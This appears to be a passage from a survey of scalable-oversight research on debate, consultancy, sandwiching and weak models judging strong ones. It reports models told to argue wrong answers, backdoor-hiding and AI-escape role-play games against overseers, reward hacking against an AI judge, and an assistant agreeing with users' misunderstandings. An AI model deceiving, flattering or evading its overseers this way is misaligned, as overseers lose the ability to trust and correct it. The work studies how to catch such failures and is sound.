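Khan and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They had a model write several versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the most convincing one. The debaters became more persuasive without learning anything new about the story. The researchers then held a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating for persuasiveness. The probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

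1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness, however, improved the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so they had more to gain when defending wrong ones.

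These trends come from model judges, however. The human judges in the table read arguments from GPT-4-Turbo, each chosen as the most persuasive of 16 versions. They did better in debate and often believed consultants who were wrong, which fits the same account, but their results do not show how human accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive.

Persuasion and knowledge are thus separate enough that an experimenter can increase one while holding the other fixed, and doing so changes verdicts. They are still related, since the choice of underlying model best predicted persuasiveness, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the weaker models. Persuasiveness, as Khan and colleagues use the term, also includes choosing good quotations, which favours the side with the evidence. Persuasion through style has no such link to the truth, and Liu and colleagues found that it moves human judges towards whichever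 side uses it.

Khan and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between human judges who could question the debaters and those who only read a transcript. This is surprising because judges in Irving and Askell's informal debates succeeded once they could ask questions throughout. One possible explanation is that judges rarely misunderstand a question about a story, so debaters have less to clear up. If so, experiments that hide a story from the judge will underestimate how much debate depends on noticing a listener's confusion.

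The debaters in these experiments are now several generations old, and GPT-4's clumsy lies are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Later studies have mostly confirmed that debate is more reliable than a single persuasive speaker, with some exceptions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that model judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. But when each party gave only one speech, more skilled consultants also made the judges more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a result closer to what Khan and colleagues found with consultants. When a single model trained on a judge's verdicts in mathematics, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell.

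Human judges have continued to be more accurate after debate than after consultancy in experiments with newer debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had views about COVID-19 judged claims about it correctly 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues also found that human judges' accuracy improved after debate but not after consultancy.

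## Sandwiching experiments with non-experts and experts

Sandwiching uses a real model, so the experimenter doesn't have to find a person whose mix of skills resembles a model's. Researchers usually use average scores to show that the model falls between non-experts and experts, but an average can hide questions that a non-expert gets right and the model gets wrong.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

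Bowman and colleagues were the first to test Cotra's proposal, using a simplified version. Their non-experts could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two existing tests replaced the experts. One test was MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions come mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The other was QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories, which debate researchers have also used. Participants had five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model received the whole text.

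Surge AI, a data-labelling company, provided five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and could reset the conversation so that it would not keep its answers consistent with earlier replies. They saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. They seem to have learned little from this, because their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

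| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best when it reasoned step by step 20 times and the researchers kept the reasoning that a second model rated highest. People working with the model beat this result by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

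The experiment only weakly showed that the model was better than the non-experts and worse than experts, especially on MMLU. One person in each group scored far higher alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model, so Bowman and colleagues left those two out. They concede that this makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Even without the high scorer, people working alone on MMLU scored the same as the model did when asked directly. No experts took part. The 90% for MMLU is a guess by its creators at what a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

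Participants' notes suggest that they were better than the model at some things and worse at others. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and single facts before asking the whole question, so that a false answer would not influence them. They also asked the model separately whether each option was true or false, with a reset in between, and compared the replies. The model often accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also agreed with participants' misunderstandings.

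### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that this kind of questioning explained much of the success. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the transcripts and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result: participants may have answered the questions they could answer themselves and deferred to the model on the rest. They sent the model an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer, and accuracy was highest when participants had not consulted the model at all. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. A replication with a stronger model found a similar pattern.

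Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because they lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The transcripts therefore don't show that questioning the model was useless. Participants exchanged several messages with the model on most questions they got right, so they don't seem to have simply deferred to it. *Confirmation bias* claims only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

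A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, suggests that the strategy could explain all of it. MMLU questions have four options, so somebody who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. Suppose this person copies the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those too. The total is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

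which is about what people achieved with the model. The close match is partly luck. The model probably does worse on questions that people find hard, which would lower the total, while a better way of prompting it would raise the total. But a gain of this size does not require anyone to find a mistake in what the model says.

The explanation doesn't work for QuALITY, where the length of the conversation had no significant relationship with accuracy. Participants didn't already know the answers to questions about an obscure story, so they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up, or searched the story for names it had mentioned. Because they checked the model's claims against the story, the QuALITY result is better evidence for oversight than the MMLU result, although it depends on having a text to check.

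### An example with 100 questions

In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a non-expert answers 50. If the model also answers those 50 correctly, the non-expert can't get more than 70 right by choosing between her answer and the model's.

Now suppose that she is right on 12 of the 30 questions the model gets wrong, and that she can tell which questions she knows. She answers the 50 she knows and copies the model on the other 50, of which it gets 32 right. Together they score 82, which beats the model by 12 even though she hasn't checked any of its answers. If a better model gets 90 right and she is right on only 2 of its 10 errors, the same strategy scores 92, so the team does better but her contribution drops from 12 to 2.

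| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 90 |
| Model's errors on which she is right | 12 | 2 |
| Score if she answers what she knows and copies the rest | 82 | 92 |
| Model's score on the 50 questions she cannot answer | 32 | 42 |

The last row suggests checking any sandwiching result by reporting accuracy separately for the questions the non-expert could not answer alone. If she copies the weaker model's answers, she gets 32 of those 50 right, or 64%. A method that helps her judge the model's answers should do better. A stricter check uses only the 18 questions that both she and the model get wrong, where copying scores zero.

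For this check, participants have to attempt the same questions alone before they see the model's answers. Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the two conditions, so their results can't be divided in this way. Lucky guesses are also a problem, because if there are only two options, a person will be right on about half of the questions she knows nothing about. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking how confident she is, or by seeing whether other non-experts get the question right.

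The example also assumes that she never overrules the model when it is right. Suppose she is equally sure of her wrong answers to 15 questions that the weaker model gets right. The team then scores 67, worse than the model alone. As models improve, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule, so overconfidence does more harm.

### When people knew few of the answers

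*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments in which participants' prior knowledge could not help much. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. Each question had two options, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, with the help of GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was right for three of the four. Alone, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answers. The half of the participants who had first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%.

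The extended version of *Confirmation bias* gives enough detail to count corrections and new errors separately. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. The model was right in the other 576 cases, but people's overall accuracy of 71% implies that they ended up wrong or undecided in about 100 of those, which is more than the number of errors they corrected.

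Not all of the 72 corrections came from scrutiny. In 20 of them, the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining several of its replies, or did both. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that lies competently or is consistently wrong. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is encouraging for debate, although this comparison was exploratory.

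Participants also took tests of general reasoning, but their scores barely predicted how well they supervised the model. Accuracy correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with skill at syllogisms at 0.15. The true correlations could be considerably higher, because four questions give a very noisy measure of a person's accuracy. Still, these results don't support choosing supervisors by general ability alone.

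The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check the model's claims. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 had answered every question, and 75% of its answers were correct. One group also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research. That group was right 73% of the time and the other 74%, so neither did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

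Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant reasoned that an answer had to be right because nothing they found specifically contradicted it. The research points GPT-4 suggested didn't solve this problem, partly because many were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

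Another ten people used the web alone and scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the other groups, which had both the web and GPT-4, did no better than one would expect from either source alone.

The researchers tested only simple forms of help, and they say their results imply little about stronger methods such as multi-round debate. The results do establish a baseline that any such method should beat, which is the accuracy of a supervisor who accepts everything the model says. If the model is right 75% of the time, this supervisor is also right 75% of the time.

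### When experts no longer outscore the model

In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that seemed well suited to sandwiching. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes their hope that the questions' difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

The difference between experts and non-experts has been measured on GPQA. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they identified in retrospect as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web. The non-experts therefore knew little that could help them correct a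 model, which makes GPQA a better test of oversight than MMLU.

Researchers mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond. It contains the 198 questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, so a non-expert had plenty of room to improve on its answers. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% as of 1 September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 close behind. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so high.

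The expert figures for GPQA give only a rough ceiling for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 65%, but that figure is for the full GPQA set. The creators selected Diamond questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly, so those experts' accuracy on Diamond is 100%. A new expert would probably score between 65% and 100%. Even so, a model at 95% is unlikely to be clearly worse than such experts, so Diamond no longer works for sandwiching experiments with the best models.

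Even with a perfect answer key, it would still be a poor test of oversight, because a score of 95.45% leaves only nine wrong answers. A method that helped non-experts correct a third of them would raise accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points. MMLU now has the same problem. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, reports that models now score above 90% on it. That is already above the estimate that Bowman and colleagues used for a committee of experts.

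An experimenter can use an older model, which makes more mistakes, so that the model's ability again falls between that of the non-experts and the experts. But the older model's mistakes may be easier to spot than a new model's, so success with the older model would not show that the method still works with the new one.

### Flaws with a known location

Experimenters can also use wrong solutions whose flaws they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of correct and flawed solutions. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth covers a mix of law, Lojban and surgery. Experts checked the solutions and marked or described the errors. Some flaws were natural mistakes by models, while others came from experts or from models told to introduce an error.

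Each solution can be used to measure whether someone correctly judges it as right or flawed, and whether they identify the actual flaw. One part of the programming collection contains arguments that give the correct verdict on a program but fail to identify what is wrong with it. A person could agree with such a verdict without noticing that the reasoning is bad. Because the flaw is recorded, experimenters can measure the two abilities separately, which multiple-choice tests don't allow.

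It does not remove the influence of prior knowledge, because a non-expert may recognise a flaw from something she already knew. Experimenters would still need to test her on the solution without help. The expert baseline is also weak here. A clinician provided it for the medical collection, but for the science and mathematics collections the researchers used agreement between the solution writers and a language model, o3, about where the first error was. The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports that leading models already matched or exceeded its conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the collections, but it still recommends the data for testing weaker judges.

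If experimenters plant a flaw themselves, they don't need anyone more capable than the model to find it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had people supervise an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which contained a defect that caused no obvious failure. The study separately measured how well people thought they had checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they found and fixed the defect, so that confidence or diligence wasn't mistaken for effectiveness. However, planted defects may not resemble a capable model's mistakes, let alone errors designed to escape detection. Recchia and colleagues likewise suggest extending their collections with errors from models trained to avoid detection.

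### Steering a specification

Real supervisors often have to say what they want before there is any answer to check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to this problem. A non-expert who wants a website gives only a short request, and the model has to write a requirements document that describes in detail what the site should do.

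Their system divides the document into a tree of smaller topics and asks the user about each in turn. The user chooses between options or ranks them, and may say that they don't know or don't care. The system then updates the remaining topics to fit the answers. When it has covered them all, it writes the document, which receives a score for the share of the intended requirements it satisfies. Zhou and colleagues compared this with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that asked no questions:

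| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with an ordinary conversation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree was only 0.021 better than the coding tool.

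Zhou and colleagues' sandwiching experiment involved almost no people. In the main tests, another model, DeepSeek-R1, stood in for the non-expert. They chose it partly because GPT-5 and Claude would not play a user who doesn't know or doesn't care. A language model also wrote the target documents, based on real websites, and another scored the results. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but such a small test can only suggest that the method works.

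The simulated user, DeepSeek-R1, also had an advantage over real non-experts. It could see the target document while it answered, so it had access to the detailed requirements. A person who asks for a recipe-sharing website may have no opinion about many of those requirements until somebody explains them. The experiment therefore shows that structured questions can draw out a detailed intention that already exists, which is easier than helping somebody form one.

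Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions. Rewarding it only for avoiding "don't care" answers raised the average score in tests with GPT-5 from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding a reward based on the quality of the document, as a stand-in for an expert's judgement, raised it to 0.659. Feedback from the simulated non-expert alone produced about 30% of the improvement achieved with both rewards. This is close to the comparison between non-expert and expert supervision in Cotra's design.

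### Using knowledge that the model lacks

Discounting a non-expert's contribution because she already knew some of the answers may seem unfair. A supervisor's job is to get good results, so if she can correct 12 of a model's 30 errors from memory, she should. For some time, doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI systems will know things the systems don't, including recent events and facts about the particular patient or client, and a method that made them ignore this knowledge would be worse.

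She can also use the model's accuracy on the questions she knows to estimate its accuracy on the ones she can't answer, though the two sets may not be equally difficult. In the example with 100 questions, the weaker model is right on 38 of the 50 she knows (76%), but on only 32 of the other 50 (64%). For the stronger model, the figures are 96% and 84%. She would therefore overestimate both models' accuracy on the questions she can't answer by 12 percentage points. A deceptive model might mislead her much more if it could guess which questions she was able to check.

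Complementary knowledge is therefore a legitimate part of oversight for as long as it lasts, and an experiment measuring how well today's teams perform should include it. But a gain from such knowledge does not show that people can supervise a model that knows everything they know. *Confirmation bias* makes the same point about the MMLU result, since future models will probably have more complete factual knowledge.

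As models improve, some of a supervisor's knowledge should stay useful for longer than her knowledge of exam answers. A model can learn more medicine than any patient, but the patient still has to tell it which side effects she would rather live with. The website experiment is about this kind of knowledge, and a better model would still need the user's answers. But knowing what she wants would not tell the user that the finished website has a security hole.

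## Experiments in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one

A sandwiching study with people takes weeks to organise, and a single question can take a participant tens of minutes. Some researchers therefore use a weaker language model in place of the non-experts, a method they call artificial sandwiching, and get results within hours. They also have more tasks to choose from, since they only need one that the weaker model can't do alone. They can create such a task by limiting what the weaker model sees, for instance by showing it only a few pages of a document that the stronger model can read in full.

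Using a weaker model as the overseer works best for trying out a protocol before people use it. For example, researchers can compare one round of debate with three on thousands of questions, then use human participants only for whichever looks better. But the trial gives researchers no practice in working with people, and its result applies to human overseers only if the weaker model falls short in the same ways they would.

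### Why agreeing is too easy

Two models trained to be helpful assistants have no obvious conflict of interest. If one is simply better at the task, the weaker model does best by accepting whatever the stronger one proposes, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Researchers usually have to add a conflict, for example by telling one debater to defend a wrong answer.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show how a study can miss this problem by counting only the judge's right answers. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model answers as it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score very well.

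Their alternative is to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. Let *p*<sub>true</sub> be the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

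If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be. The measure still relies on models that lie competently when told to, but GPT-4 was a poor liar in Michael and colleagues' debates.

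### Nine tasks and four judges

In most early debate experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so the gap between debaters and judge should come from several capabilities and not only from missing information.

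The experiments used nine tasks with 128 two-option questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge saw the same material as the debaters, so any gap between them came from the models themselves. The ninth task included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Of these, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the image task had no judge weaker than the debaters.

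Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, however, so Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge who simply answered the question alone, without the article if there was one:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
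|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When no information was hidden from the judges, debate did not help the weakest one, Gemma 7B, probably because it could not make use of the arguments. Nor did it help Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already as capable as the debaters. The two judges in between are the relevant ones for studying oversight, and they gained little or nothing from debate. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

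In these experiments, a lead in one skill carried over to others to some extent. Judging ability roughly followed the models' reported capabilities, with Gemma 7B last and Gemini 1.5 Pro first, as the general factor in benchmark scores would predict. Stronger models also tended to be more persuasive debaters, although GPT-3.5 persuaded less often than its general ability would suggest. The judges in that comparison were Gemini models, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that these judges favoured arguments from models in their own family. If so, measured persuasiveness partly reflects the match between debater and judge.

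They also suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for a language model. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, and much less on weighing opposing arguments. A model could therefore be a worse judge than its other scores suggest. The same problem doesn't obviously apply to people, who hear arguments all their lives.

Kenton and colleagues also looked only at cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The stronger model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. Judges noticed its wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they did slightly worse in debate when it had chosen correctly. Debate therefore suits oversight better, because oversight is meant to catch the stronger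 model's mistakes, though an experimenter who trusted the model would prefer consultancy.

### From one general score to a score for each role

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a model's Chatbot Arena rating predicts its performance as an overseer and as the party overseen. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers have the models play games against each other in both roles. Each model receives two further Elo ratings per game, one for overseeing and one for trying to defeat oversight.

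They expect the relation between general rating *g* and rating in a role *E* to have three parts:

- *E* = *E*<sub>1</sub> if *g* is at most *g*<sub>1</sub>
- *E* = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>) if *g* is between *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>
- *E* = *E*<sub>2</sub> if *g* is at least *g*<sub>2</sub>

Below *g*<sub>1</sub>, the model can't play at all, and above *g*<sub>2</sub>, it can't improve. In between, each additional point of general rating adds *α* points to its rating in the role. The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game, in which models wrote programs that played for them, and found roughly the expected shape. For the main games, they used simpler lines where the data did not show both plateaus.

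| Game | What the overseer does | What the overseen model does | Change in role ratings as general rating rises | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Plays the killer | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges | Debates | The judge's rises, the debater's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Inspects a program for hidden behaviour | Hides a backdoor in it | The overseer's barely rises, the other's rises steeply | 10.0% |
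| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Plays that system | The overseer's rises, the other's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a chain of oversight with the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success. At each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

If a model's general rating were also its rating in every role, an overseer rated 400 points below the model it oversees would succeed with probability 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. Adding an intermediate model would lower this to 5.8%, because both 200-point steps would have to succeed and each would do so 24% of the time. Debate's success rate is far above 9.1%, so the gap in general ratings alone predicts it poorly.

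The reason becomes clearer if we write out the gap in the game itself. Take an overseer with general rating *g* and an overseen model that is Δ points ahead, both on the sloping parts of their lines. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the slope for the overseer's role, *m*<sub>2</sub> the slope for the other role, and *c* the difference between the two lines when *g* is zero. The overseen model's lead in the game is then

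*c* + (*m*<sub>2</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*g* + *m*<sub>2</sub>Δ.

For a given game, the general gap Δ determines this lead only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise the lead also depends on how capable the overseer is. In debate, *m*<sub>2</sub> is close to zero, so making the debaters stronger has little effect, while a better judge helps a good deal. In Backdoor Code, nearly the reverse is true.

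Even when each role has a separate rating, the attacker's rating can combine programming and concealment, two skills that may not improve together. Stronger models won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, however, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape detection in these tests.

The lines are only rough. Engels and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena may measure how much people like a model's replies rather than how capable it is. On one of four sets of debate questions, neither role's rating changed much with general ability. Engels and colleagues also say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. A model that misses them has a weakness that human programmers usually don't, so its success rate may not predict how well a human inspector would do.

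### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The clearest evidence about which lead matters comes from Elasky and colleagues, who tested five pairings in which a stronger model was both proposer and critic and a weaker one was the judge. The judges could see everything the debaters saw. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and in the consultancy baseline the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so neither protocol was handicapped by making a model argue for an answer the experimenter had chosen. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual-logic puzzles.

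Accuracy can make a careless judge look good, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. For the class of correct solutions, F1 is

2*t* / (2*t* + *f* + *m*),

where *t* is the number of solutions the judge rightly placed in the class, *f* the number wrongly placed in it and *m* the number that belonged there but that the judge missed. Macro-F1 is the average of this value and the same value for incorrect solutions. If 75% of solutions are correct and a judge approves them all, accuracy is 75%. F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.43.

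| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone: stronger model, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
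| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

A point is 0.01. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself, such as tracing the program on an input, instead of repeating what the debaters said. The gains are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of 3 to 5 points.

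Debate helped in the two pairings with the largest leads in solve rate, 50 and 32 points. The evidence against using solve rates as a guide therefore depends heavily on one pairing, Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B, where debate helped despite the smallest lead of the five. The gain in that pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant.

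For debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at classifying solutions. It was clearly better in the three pairings where debate succeeded, and the judges' scores after debate were within 3 points of the critic's own. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was only 0.7 points better than one judge, Qwen3-4B, and slightly worse than the other, gpt-oss-20B. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that difference doesn't explain why debate helped in some and not in others.

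The judge also has to check what the critic says. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, but it did its own checking in 91% of the correct verdicts it gave after a debate. gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems but did its own checking in only 31% of its correct verdicts. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that how well a model solves problems doesn't predict how carefully it will judge.

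Two programming problems show the difference. In one, the program had to build a tree for which certain numbers add up to a requested total. It rejected totals below *n* for a tree with *n* nodes, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for example, it would accept a total of 4, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, ran through the sample inputs and approved the solution. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it itself, made up a new test and rejected the solution.

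In the other problem, the program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic named that input, although it misstated what the program would print. gpt-oss-20B then wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero. There was no such rule, and the judge approved the solution with 99% confidence without actually checking the input the critic had named.

Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. They rejected correct solutions about as often as in consultancy. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts in the three successful pairings and did not improve the results.

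The researchers also gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which matched the critic in ability. After consultancy, it scored 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the original judge. After debate, the stronger judge scored 0.837 and the original 0.833, so the gain from debate was only 3.3 points for the stronger judge, compared with 14 for the original. This is consistent with the idea that a critic helps a judge mainly by providing an ability the judge lacks.

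There were only five pairings, and a better critic always came with a judge that checks, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues add that because the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, the effect of the critic's lead can't be cleanly separated from that of broader differences in capability. Also, a language model, Claude Opus, classified which verdicts involved real checking, and nobody has compared its classifications with a human reviewer's. However, its errors would have to be very uneven to explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

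### An audit before using debate

Elasky and colleagues propose an audit that uses a small sample of questions that resemble the intended use and have known answers. The critic and the judge each rule on the same proposed answers, and the judge does so without hearing any argument. The developer then checks whether the judge tests the critic's objections or merely repeats them.

With about 976 problems, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of 3 points between protocols in one pairing and 5 points in another. Because random error grows as the sample shrinks, a rough calculation puts the smallest detectable difference at 10 to 14 points for 100 problems. A critic's lead over a judge is probably about as hard to measure, so a developer with a small sample could easily miss a useful lead.

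The answer key has to be reliable too. In earlier programming debates, judges approved wrong solutions far more often after a debate than when they saw only the solution (90% versus 30%). The researchers traced this to the benchmark, BigCodeBench. They reviewed it and found problems with 646 of its 1,140 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or tests that rejected valid programs. Such errors especially affect debate because a critic can win by pointing to a faulty test. An audit based on an answer key with such errors could reject a protocol that works.

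The judge's instructions also affect its scores. Simpler instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774 but lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that model produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. The capability gap between critic and judge in an audit may therefore change when somebody rewrites the judge's instructions.

The judge in this procedure could be a person instead of a model. A developer could ask the people who will supervise the system to judge the same answers, and then see how often they test an objection for themselves. This would take longer, but the developer would not have to assume that a small model and a person need the same kind of help.

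### What a handicap takes away

An experimenter can create a weak overseer by choosing a weaker model or by handicapping a capable one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind experiment that does both. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgments replace human ratings. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions.

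The smaller model could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model it was judging could solve at the start. The supposedly stronger model overtook it only after some training. Calling the smaller model "weaker" was therefore a prediction about what training would bring out, because the smaller model started ahead on the only skill the researchers measured in both.

In a further experiment, they prevented the judge from reasoning in writing before its verdict and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, expecting that it could then no longer solve the problems by itself. Training reduced the reliability of its verdicts fastest when it saw only the solution, more slowly when a critic also spoke, and most slowly when the solver could reply. The judge without these limits had gained nothing from the reply. This fits the idea that a judge needs the debate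 more when it is less able to solve the problems itself.

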